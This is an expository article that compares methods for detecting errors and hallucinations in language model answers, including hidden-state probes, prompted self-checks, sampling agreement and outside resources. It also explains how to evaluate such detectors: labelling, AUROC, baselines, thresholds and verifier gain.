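# Detecting errors in language model output: hidden states, self-checking prompts and outside resources compared

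## Where an error detector gets its signal

Error detection for language models means judging whether a model's output is wrong when the correct answer isn't available. A detector is any procedure that takes a question and a model's answer and returns a score for how likely the answer is to be wrong. A person or program can then withhold, re-check or discard the answers with the highest scores.

Much of this research is called hallucination detection. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a hallucination as content that is fluent and grammatical but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. "Error" is a broader term that also covers a wrong step in a mathematical solution or a program that fails its tests. Fluency makes errors hard to detect. Early language models often produced obvious nonsense, as Alansari and Luqman point out, but a modern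 model's wrong answers read just like its right ones. Such answers are not rare. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) cites figures from RAGTruth, a collection of model responses to supplied passages in which human annotators marked what the passages did not support. GPT-4, a model from 2023, put unsupported content into 9.3% of its responses, and weaker models of the time did so in more than half.

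### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer A to a question Q is therefore a product, which Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, take as the starting point for their benchmark of detectors:

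P(A | Q) = P(a₁ | Q) × P(a₂ | Q, a₁) × P(a₃ | Q, a₁, a₂) × …

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the answer has probability 0.144. The third token's low probability may mean that the model is close to guessing. It may also mean only that the model had several good ways to say the same thing, which is one reason a low probability is an imperfect sign of error.

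Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question should yield the same answer each time. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can give different answers. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Another setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most probable tokens that together hold a share p of the probability. Li and colleagues draw five extra answers per question at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9 for the detectors that compare a model's answers with one another.

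A language model has dozens of layers between the input text and the logits. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) describes the layers as refining these vectors step by step until the last layer yields the probabilities. In the models that Rathmayr and colleagues used, the vectors range from 2,048 numbers in a model with 3 billion parameters to 5,120 in a model with 14 billion. A model with 40 layers computes 20,000 vectors for a text of 500 tokens, so anyone who wants to use them to find errors must first decide which ones to examine.

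The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states from answers they have already marked right or wrong. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the simplest form. Take the hidden state u at one chosen layer and one chosen token, multiply it by a list of learned weights w, and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1:

probability of error = σ(wᵀu)

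The token can be one near the end of the finished answer or the last token of the question. In the second case, the probe makes its prediction before the model has written anything.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

Unlike a detector, which leaves the answer unchanged, a correction method produces a different answer, and it can do so without establishing that the old one was wrong. For example, in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) give a model several of its own candidate solutions, prompt it for a better one, and repeat this over several rounds. This improves accuracy but doesn't score any of the candidates, so users can't use it to identify which answers to distrust.

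Detection and correction overlap when a system uses a detector to choose among candidate answers. In *Verifying Large Language Models' Reasoning Paths via Correlation Matrix Rank*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) sample several solutions to a mathematical problem and hold a vote in which the solutions their detector rates higher get more weight. They compare the result only with methods that verify solutions without rewriting them. An accuracy gain in such an experiment is only indirect evidence about detection, because weighting can help only on problems where at least one sample was right. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks and detectors, similarly includes correction methods only if they have an explicit detection stage.

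### Three sources

In their account of earlier work, Liu and colleagues sort detectors into three directions, which they call representation-based, prompt engineering-based and external sources-based.

Representation-based detectors look for signs of correctness in a model's internal computation. Liu and colleagues describe a study of attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next. A model was more likely to answer a factual question correctly when it gave more attention to the tokens stating what the question required. The study's researchers then trained a regression on the attention weights of all layers to estimate the probability that an answer met the requirement.

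Prompt-based detectors prompt the model again to check its answer. SelfCheck does this in four stages for each step of a solution. The model identifies what the step was meant to achieve, collects the relevant information, redoes the step, and compares the result with the original. External-resource detectors use something outside the model, such as a knowledge base, a tool or a specially trained verifier. CRITIC, for instance, passes the arithmetic in an answer to a calculator.

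Liu and colleagues find a different limitation in each approach. Representation-based studies mostly dealt with single entities in simple facts (a subject, a relation, an object), and they think these methods are hard to extend to reasoning, where the answer is a chain of steps. Prompting requires extra model calls and is limited by the model's own ability to evaluate. External sources require additional resources and computation, which may limit how far they scale.

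Liu and colleagues use these objections to motivate their own detector, which reads hidden states, handles long reasoning and needs no trained verifier. The objections vary in strength. The one about long reasoning has more to do with what researchers had tried by 2025 than with hidden states themselves, and Li and colleagues have since tested eight hidden-state detectors on tasks that include mathematics, code and tool use. The objection to self-judgement is more fundamental. Liu and colleagues don't extend it to hidden states, but it applies there too, because when a model has the facts wrong, its hidden states reflect the same mistakes. For external sources, cost is probably a smaller problem than the quality of the documents. Alansari and Luqman note that incomplete, outdated or irrelevant documents can make a detector miss errors or flag true statements.

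In their abstract, Liu and colleagues count elaborate prompts among the "external resources" that their method avoids, but in the related-work section they give prompting its own category. The separate category is more useful because a prompt adds no information about the world beyond what its author wrote into it.

### Borderline cases

Many detectors do not fit neatly into any of the three descriptions, but most can be classified by where they get the information that could expose an error. This matters in practice because detectors that draw on the same source tend to fail together. Alansari and Luqman give the example of uncertainty scores and repeated sampling, which both struggle when a model is confident and wrong, so combining them may be no more robust than using either alone.

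A detector can average the log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer and treat an answer with a low average as suspect. The model's last layer produces these values while the model writes the answer, so the detector needs no further prompt or outside resource and belongs with those that read internal computation. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to an affirmative reply when prompted to judge whether a proposed answer is right, which makes it a prompt-based detector with a numerical output. The logit margin, the difference between the raw scores for YES and NO after such a question, is also prompt-based.

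SelfCheckGPT samples several more answers to a question and measures how far they support or contradict the main one. Because sampling methods don't ask the model for a verdict, Venkatraman and colleagues class majority voting as "implicit" verification, separate from self-verification. But sampling and self-verification both get their information from running the same model again, so agreement is best grouped with the prompted check. Some detectors also use a second model. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. In the version Li and colleagues run, a separate language-inference model determines whether two answers mean the same thing. It checks only whether the answers match, so if all five samples name the same wrong city, it will correctly classify them as agreeing. Belikova and Rykov make the general point that consistency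 is only an indirect proxy for factual support.

An error detector can get its signal from a second model that reads the first one's text. Rathmayr and colleagues give the retrieved passages, the question and the finished response to an "observer" model that did not write the response. A probe reads the observer's hidden states, averaged over the tokens of the response, and returns the probability that the passages fail to support the response. The observer itself generates no text. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, use small local models in a similar way. Liu and colleagues use the hidden states of LLaMA2-13B to score solutions by GPT-3.5, whose internals are not public.

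A detector that reads an observer model's hidden states is representation-based, but its information comes from outside the generator. It comes from the observer and, in the work of Rathmayr and colleagues, from the passages as well. Using an observer seems to lose little accuracy, even though only the generator's own activations could hold traces of how it arrived at the answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes on text that other models had written. The probes typically came within 0.02 to 0.04 of their same-model AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Gupta and Buscaldi tried to locate the token where a hallucination begins and found that an observer could match or beat the generator's own states, even when the observer was the smaller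 model. Much of what a probe picks up is therefore probably information that would appear in any competent model's activations as it reads the text, rather than knowledge private to the generator. Belikova and Rykov still want researchers to report the substitution, because another model's states are a different signal.

Where a detector's information comes from is separate from how the detector reads it, as a comparison by Rathmayr and colleagues illustrates. They asked the same four observers directly whether each response was supported, and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. This gave an AUROC of 0.418 to 0.728, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for the probes. They conclude that the hidden state contains information missing from the observer's answer. That may be so, but the probes were also trained on 15,090 labelled responses, while the prompted observers had no such training.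 The experiment does not separate the effect of this training from the effect of access to the hidden state.

A trained verifier is a model that has learned from labelled solutions to score new ones. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) distinguishes outcome verifiers, which score the final answer, from process verifiers, which score each step. A discriminative verifier returns a number, while a generative one writes a critique and a judgement. Liu and colleagues count all of these as external sources, which they are relative to the generator. Unlike a calculator or an encyclopedia, however, a verifier adds no new fact about the particular answer. It has only what it learned in training, and it can be wrong about a problem for the same reasons the generator was.

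The hardest detector to classify is a model trained to check its own answers. V and colleagues list it as self-verification, a branch of generative verifiers. Venkatraman and colleagues call it external because someone had to train a verifier, even if the generator and verifier are now the same network. Their reasoning has merit, since the training added labels from outside. But the same reasoning would make a probe external, because it learns from labels too, and nobody classifies probes that way. Belikova and Rykov avoid the problem by treating supervision as a separate dimension that applies to every family of detector. On that view, a trained self-checker is still a prompt-based detector, but one trained on a large amount of labelled data.

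### Sorting by access and by research tradition

A common alternative is to sort detectors by how much access they need to the generator. White-box methods need internal signals such as hidden states and attention maps, gray-box methods need token probabilities, and black-box methods need only text. This division is a sensible starting point when the generator is already fixed. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) explains that white-box methods are typically feasible only for self-hosted models, while commercial interfaces commonly expose token probabilities but not internal states.

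Authors disagree about which signals count as gray-box. Li and colleagues put token probabilities and P(True) in this category, as does *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026). Belikova and Rykov have no gray-box category and class both as white-box. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers models that also take images, has no gray-box category either, but it counts logits as black-box output. A sentence such as "white-box detectors do better" thus means different things in different papers. The category can even depend on how a method is implemented. One version of semantic entropy weights the samples by their likelihoods, while discrete semantic entropy just counts them and needs only the text.

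A detector's level of access to the model is also a poor guide to what information it can use. Belikova and Rykov's black-box category includes prompted judges, pipelines that check each claim against retrieved documents, fine-tuned text classifiers and sampling methods. All of these work with a closed model, but only some consult outside evidence. Li and colleagues test sixteen detectors across all three levels of access, but none looks anything up, so their benchmark cannot compare internal signals with external ones.

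The second alternative follows the history of the field. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two research traditions. Fact verification grew out of information retrieval and work on fake news. It estimates whether a claim conflicts with a body of evidence, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote the claim. Hallucination detection arrived with large language models and deals only with what they generate. Its methods may use evidence too, but they mostly rely on signals from the generation process, such as uncertainty, activations and agreement between samples.

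This division explains a gap in the evidence, though it is of little help in choosing a detector. A standard test set for fact verification, such as FEVER, consists of finished claims with labels. Most hallucination detectors cannot run on it because the claims don't come with a model whose hidden states can be read or whose answers can be sampled again. Stored model outputs solve this problem only for the models that wrote them. The two traditions therefore developed separate benchmarks, metrics and publication venues, and Su and colleagues had to build a framework that generates new answers from any chosen model before they could compare both kinds of method on the same text. Verifiers for mathematics and code belong to neither tradition. Most come from research on test-time scaling, which uses extra computation on each question and needs a way to pick the best of many attempts.

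The source of a detector's signal largely determines the other costs of running it. Labelled data is often the largest expense before the detector checks its first answer. Belikova and Rykov observe that more supervision often improves accuracy on data like the training data but makes a detector harder to move to another model, subject or definition of error.

| Source of signal | Access to the generator | Preparation in advance | Work for each answer |
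|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's hidden states | Internal activations | Choice of layer and token; usually labelled answers to train a probe | A small calculation on states saved during writing |
| Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | A threshold | An average over numbers already computed |
| Prompted judgement | Text; token probabilities for P(True) | A prompt and a threshold | One further model call, or several for staged checks |
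| Sampling agreement | Text, with repeated queries | A way to compare answers, sometimes a language-inference model | Several further answers and their comparison |
| Second model's hidden states | Text | An open model to do the reading; labelled answers to train a probe | One pass of the second model over the text |
| Documents | Text | A searchable collection and a method of comparison | A search, then a check of the answer or of each claim |
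| Tool, such as a calculator or code runner | Text | The tool, and a way to put the answer into a form it accepts | One or more tool runs |
| Trained verifier | Text | Labelled solutions or steps, and a training run | A score for the answer or for every step; a written critique if the verifier is generative |

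## How to test a detector before relying on it

A detector's published score is a weak guide to how well it will work on another model or another kind of question, so anyone who plans to rely on a detector should first test it on questions with known answers. The tester has the model answer the questions, labels each answer right or wrong, runs the detector, and compares its scores with those of much simpler methods. The tester then chooses a threshold, the score above which an answer counts as suspect. A mistake in this process can make a useless detector look excellent or a good one look useless, and the research literature has examples of both.

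### Collecting the model's own answers

The test answers should come from the model that the detector will check, under the prompts and sampling settings of normal use. Many benchmarks instead supply a right and a wrong answer to each question, which the model only reads. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) used supplied answers to test detectors on three models with weights compressed to 4 bits to fit on a consumer graphics card. Probes reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000 on four datasets, while methods based on sampling agreement never exceeded 0.541, which is close to guessing.

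The sampling methods could hardly have done better on this test. They draw fresh answers from the question alone and ignore the supplied answer, so the right and wrong answers to a question get the same score. A detector that ties on every such pair has an AUROC of 0.5, however well it works in its intended use. Aiersilan therefore attributes the result to the test design, not the methods. The design may also have inflated the probes' scores. The probes could have learned a difference in style between the benchmarks' true and false answers, and the study has no baseline that looks only at the answers' wording to check for this.

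Some test sets include the correct answer in the model's prompt. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, audited six and found that four put it there alongside a hallucinated answer. To measure how much this helps a detector, they built a control that compares the word frequencies of the two answers without using a model's internal states. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used question-answering set, where their own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers instead, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

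The rerun is better evidence than the control. A high control score shows that the label can be predicted from the text, but a particular probe may not have used that information. Several detectors in the audit stayed near 0.5 on HaluEval despite this leak. Surface wording may also explain some of the probes' success on HaluBench, one of the audit's cleaner test sets, where the model answers freely. DRIFT and an older probe both reached 0.91 there, but the text control reached 0.77.

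The correct answer can leak into a checking prompt as well. In *Improving the Reliability of LLMs*, Kumar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) had models verify their own answers and reported about 90% accuracy on FEVER. Their verification prompt contained the question, the model's answer, retrieved documents and the correct answer from the dataset, so the model only had to compare two answers. Their version of self-consistency also compared each of nine sampled answers with the correct one, so neither procedure can run on a question whose correct answer is unknown.

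When a detector learns from labelled answers, all the answers to a question must also go into the same set, either training or test. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes an earlier paper on the same model whose results were too high because each source item had several rows and a random split scattered them across both sets.

### Labelling the answers

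The quickest way to label answers as right or wrong is to measure their word overlap with a reference answer. ROUGE-L does this by finding the longest sequence of words the two have in common, and researchers count answers that score below a cut-off, such as 0.3, as wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) had three people label 200 answers that a Mistral model gave to search-engine questions from the NQ-Open dataset. The annotators judged only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as wrong to be wrong, compared with 74% of those marked as wrong by GPT-4o-mini, a language model used as a judge. Both methods caught 96% of the errors the annotators found. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE is probably more accurate on ordinary answers.

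ROUGE penalises length. If a model gives the right name and then three sentences of background, most of the words in its answer are missing from the reference. Janiak and colleagues found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether they were right or wrong. A detector that gives long answers higher scores will therefore look good. For example, perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's tokens were under the model, had an AUROC of 0.852 on the Mistral answers under ROUGE labels and 0.584 under the judge's labels. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but that is relative to the lower figure; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. On a Llama model's answers to trivia questions, however, perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.789. When the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information, the AUROC under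 ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain when label errors do this kind of damage. Errors that have nothing to do with the detector's scores pull its AUROC toward 0.5 but do not favour one detector over another. The size of the effect follows from the definition of AUROC. If a share α of the answers labelled right are actually wrong, and a share β of those labelled wrong are actually right, then on average

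measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With both shares at 10%, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82 and a true 0.70 as 0.66, so the better detector still ranks higher. The formula fails when the label errors and the detector's scores depend on the same thing, such as length. The errors then raise the measured AUROC of some detectors and lower that of others, and the ranking becomes wrong.

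A language model is usually a better labeller than word overlap. Santilli and colleagues had four annotators label each of 450 answers, and judges based on language models agreed with the annotators best. But such a judge can share errors with the detector, especially if the detector is also a prompted language model. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that detectors of this type scored too high when a language model had made the labels and too low when labels were flipped at random. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

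The tester also has to decide whether "wrong" means factually incorrect or different from the reference answer. If a question asks for a novel by Charles Dickens and the reference is *Bleak House*, *Hard Times* is correct but doesn't match. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines this difference using 900 human-labelled answers. Most of the errors in labels based on strict agreement with the reference were factually correct answers marked as hallucinations.

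One quick check is whether the labels imply a believable accuracy for the model. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They labelled each answer by how many tokens it shared with the right and wrong options. The detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59, though the same four had scored between 0.69 and 0.89 on trivia questions. According to the labels, the two small models answered about 60% of the questions correctly, but published results for models of that size are below 30%. The researchers conclude that the labeller failed. This is an inference, since they did not have people relabel the answers, but the mismatch was reason enough to distrust the scores.

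Sometimes the label is wrong because the answer is incomplete. Kirin first limited a model to 224 tokens on grade-school mathematics problems, and 61% of its answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that stated a readable result were correct. Many of the earlier "errors" were solutions cut off by the token limit, so a detector trained on them would have learned to predict long solutions.

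### Scoring the detector

AUROC is the usual first measure because it requires no threshold. It is the fraction of all pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. For example, if a detector gives two wrong answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The proportion of wrong answers in the test affects the margin of error but not the value itself, so a test with 200 answers can be as imprecise as a much smaller one if nearly all of them are wrong.

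A test with only a few correct answers can't rank detectors reliably, as the trivia results of Mittal and Mittal show. They ran four detectors on two models with 3 billion parameters each, and the ranking almost reversed, with a correlation of −0.80 between the two orders. Semantic entropy came last on Llama-3.2-3B with an AUROC of 0.691 and first on Qwen2.5-3B with 0.892. The researchers conclude that detector rankings do not carry over between small models. But Llama got only 12 of the 200 questions right, and Qwen got 5, so each of Qwen's right answers determined a fifth of its result. The 95% interval for semantic entropy on Llama ran from 0.499 to 0.859 and overlapped those of the other three detectors. Two random orderings of four detectors would also have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. These results are therefore weak evidence that rankings reverse between models.

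A detector may also rank answers well but give misleading probabilities. A detector is calibrated if its predicted chances of error match the actual error rates, so that about 30% of the answers given a 30% chance of error are wrong. Expected calibration error measures miscalibration by grouping answers with similar scores and averaging the gap between each group's predicted and actual error rates. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted chance of error and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A lower Brier score is better, and it reflects both calibration and the ability to tell errors from right answers.

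The best detector can depend on which of these measures is used. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares a probe with a simple entropy score, a measure of the model's uncertainty, as predictors of where a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe had the better Brier score, 0.204 against 0.214. Its AUROC was also higher by 0.033, but with only 135 groups of problems, that difference was well within the margin of error. The entropy score had the lower calibration error and missed fewer sensitive cases at a false-positive rate of 10% (64%, against 71% for the probe). Both detectors therefore missed most sensitive cases at that rate, despite an AUROC of roughly 0.75.

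### Comparing it with simple baselines

A simpler method may do as well as the detector, and answer length is the first one to try. Using the judge's labels, Janiak and colleagues scored Mistral's answers only by the average length of several samples. This gave a mean AUROC of 0.713 over three datasets, against 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. Santilli and colleagues, however, found that length was competitive under word-overlap labels but came last when a language model judged the answers. The value of length evidently varies with the models and questions, so a tester cannot rule it out without checking. Format can matter just as much. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes models that often failed by writing fragments, which ten features of the visible text could detect at least as well as a probe.

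A probe on yes-or-no judgements should outperform the logit margin, the difference between the model's logits for YES and NO. Villuri and colleagues gave models a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. The margin, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.887 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.980 in one with 8 billion. Probes reached 0.964 and 0.989. Comparing the probes only with the models' written answers would have greatly overstated how much the hidden states added, especially in the small model, which answered YES to everything.

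Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combine many cheap signals into a single baseline. It includes the identity of the answer, its form and text, the token scores, the agreement between samples, and the prompt. They then measure

gain from hidden states = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

In one task, models had to name entries in cybersecurity catalogues, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. Hidden states detected these errors well on their own but added only about 0.004 to the baseline's AUROC. There was almost no room for improvement, since for one model the identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.983. On multiple-choice questions, hidden states were weaker on their own but added more to the baseline, with a gain of 0.039 for Llama-3.1-8B even when the baseline included the full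 response. A detector's standalone AUROC is therefore a poor measure of how much it would add to a system that already has other signals.

Question difficulty is the easiest rival explanation for a detector's good score to overlook. Models make more mistakes on hard questions, so a detector can get a good AUROC by recognising hard questions without detecting anything about the answer. Kirin tested this with a probe that reads the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on logic puzzles, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. On 1,164 questions, hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.153 over a baseline of token log-probabilities. When Kirin added six facts about the question to the baseline, including prompt length and the number of proof steps, the increase shrank to 0.053, with a 95% interval that just included zero.

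Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. Kirin had 73 such pairs in the held-out data. The probe gave the right answer the better score in 74% of them, compared with 52% for the baseline with the question facts, so the probe had picked up something about the particular answer. That information was also available in the text, since a simple word-frequency classifier got 75% from the same 48 tokens.

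A detector that measures only how hard a question is can still help decide which questions to send to a human expert. It is little help in choosing among several answers to the same question, because it will give them all much the same score. Testing whether a detector can choose among answers takes more data, because it requires questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and a model that is right 94% of the time yields few of these.

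### Setting a threshold

A detector can rank answers well and still classify them badly if its threshold is wrong. The smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested judged whether each of 1,200 conclusions was valid, and half of them were. It answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, even though its logit margins ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. All the margins were positive, which put them on the YES side of the model's built-in threshold of zero. The researchers fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures in their data, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose to 81%.

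The new threshold worked on unfamiliar structures but transferred only partly to other phrasings of the question. Accuracy was 77% to 83% when the new phrasing left the margins in a similar position, and 63% to 75% when it shifted them by about two standard deviations. A tester should choose the threshold using answers that are not in the final test, and choose it again whenever the prompt changes.

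At any threshold, a detector makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some right answers (false alarms) and passes some wrong ones (false acceptances). Lowering the threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms. Papers use "false positive rate" for either kind of mistake, depending on what they count as positive. *Confidence Without Cause* uses it for the rate of false alarms, while Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use it for the rate at which a verifier accepts wrong answers.

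How far a user can trust a flag depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and a model produces 1,000 answers. If 100 of them are wrong, the detector flags 80 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so about 47% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 20 are wrong, it flags 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones, and that share falls to about 14%.

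| | 100 wrong answers | 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Right answers flagged (false alarms) | 90 | 98 |
| All flags | 170 | 114 |
| Share of flags that are true | 47% | 14% |
| Wrong answers passed (false acceptances) | 20 | 4 |
| Share of passed answers that are right | 97.6% | 99.5% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the second a reviewer would find six false alarms for every real error. Test sets often contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes flags look far more reliable than they will be in use. For example, *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) covers 11,401 instances in which a model gave the same answer to a question in two languages, and only 225 of those answers (2%) were wrong. The study ranks the instances by suspicion and has a reviewer check the top quarter. Even if that quarter contained all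 225 errors, fewer than 8% of the items checked would be wrong.

When the goal is to keep good answers, the more useful measure is verifier gain, which Lu and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Let p be the proportion of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

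verifier gain = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right ones. If it also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, that adds 16, so 54 of the 70 accepted answers (77%) are right, a gain of about 17 points over the solver alone. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, that adds 32, so 54 of 86 (63%) are right, a gain of only about 3 points. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate gives no gain, even if it accepts every right answer.

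Verifier gain doesn't measure how many answers the verifier accepts. A verifier that accepted one right answer out of the 100 and rejected the rest would have the largest possible gain, 40 points, but would be useless to most people. A tester should therefore report the share of answers accepted alongside the gain. In the example with a gain of 17 points, the verifier rejects 30 of the 100 answers, including 6 that were right.

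## Reading the model's hidden states

A model computes its hidden states as it writes an answer, so a detector can read them without another call to the model. Most of these detectors are probes, which learn from labelled answers, but a few calculate a score without training. Both kinds can rank right answers above wrong ones at rates well above chance. It is less clear how much they add to the model's text and output probabilities, and estimates of that gain have shrunk as researchers have tried stronger baselines.

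### Building a probe

The builder starts with a set of the model's own answers, labels each one right or wrong, and records the hidden state at one layer and one token of every answer. This gives one vector h per answer. Logistic regression then fits the weights w of the probe, p = σ(w · h + b), where b is a constant, by minimising

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

over the n training answers, where y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. A probe needs the penalty because it has so many weights. If the builder has 2,000 answers with 4,096 numbers each, some set of weights will almost always separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if someone has shuffled the labels. A perfect score on the training answers therefore means nothing.

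Early layers are usually a poor choice for a probe. In the smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested, probes on the first four layers had an AUROC of at most 0.60, compared with about 0.95 from layer 16 onward. Researchers usually train a probe on each layer and keep the one that does best on a validation set, because choosing the layer on the test answers would inflate the score. Villuri and colleagues chose the layer using only the training data, leaving out one logical structure at a time as they did for their threshold, and got layer 18 in all 30 rounds.

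Testing a probe on a kind of question left out of its training also helps show whether it has learned to detect errors or only to recognize the subject matter. Azaria and Mitchell did this in 2023, in one of the early studies of the method. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fed true and false statements to two models with about 7 billion parameters and recorded the activations at five layers, from the 16th to the 32nd. For each layer, they trained a small neural network on five topics and tested it on a sixth. The models did not write these statements, so the experiment is indirect evidence about whether a probe can catch a model's own mistakes.

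Azaria and Mitchell's network had three hidden layers, but later work suggests a probe needs fewer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried classifiers of several sizes in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* and kept the smallest of the ten best for each dataset. Many of these had no hidden layer, so they were logistic regressions.

Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into two statements, one answering it "Yes" and the other "No". Exactly one of the two is true, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities p₊ and p₋ that add up to one. Their method looks for a probe that minimises

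(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

on average, where the second term stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. The loss is just as low if the probe calls every true statement false, so something else must settle which end of the scale means "true". A more serious objection is that truth is not the only thing that differs between the two statements. The most prominent difference is the wording, which the method removes, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent one need not be what the model knows. Labels avoid this problem, and all the probes discussed below use them.

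### Which token to read

Researchers commonly probe the last token of the question or of the answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, detected errors better by probing what they call the exact-answer tokens, the part of the answer that determines whether it is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that part is "Hartford". They used a language model to find these tokens. The table shows AUROCs for two of their four models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on trivia and mathematics questions.

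| Signal | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the whole answer | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe on the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe on the last token written | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

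Moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raises its AUROC by 0.02 to 0.18. The same move improves the lowest logit, a score that requires no training, and brings it within 0.06 of the best probe for the Llama model. Much of the improvement therefore comes from choosing the right tokens, though not on every task. On WinoBias, which tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to, the lowest logit in the exact answer has an AUROC of only 0.53 and 0.61, while the probe reaches 0.92 and 0.93.

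The probe's position also affects what it can detect. A probe at the end of the question can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right, so it gives every sampled answer the same score. Probing the exact-answer tokens avoids this, but it suits questions with a short, definite answer. Orgad and colleagues did not test open-ended tasks, but they suggest that one might probe the most important names in a summary.

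A probe that works on one dataset often fails on another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but their measure makes this almost inevitable, because it counts an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 on the grounds that the probe has found a signal with its sign reversed. A user with no labels for the new dataset would not know to reverse it. On most pairs of datasets, the probes did little better than a baseline that uses the lowest logit in the exact answer. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. The researchers conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness, each tied to a type of task. A probe therefore needs labelled answers from the type of question it will be used on. Even within trivia questions,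 their probes were much worse at recognising errors that the model repeats in most samples than at recognising questions on which its answers vary widely.

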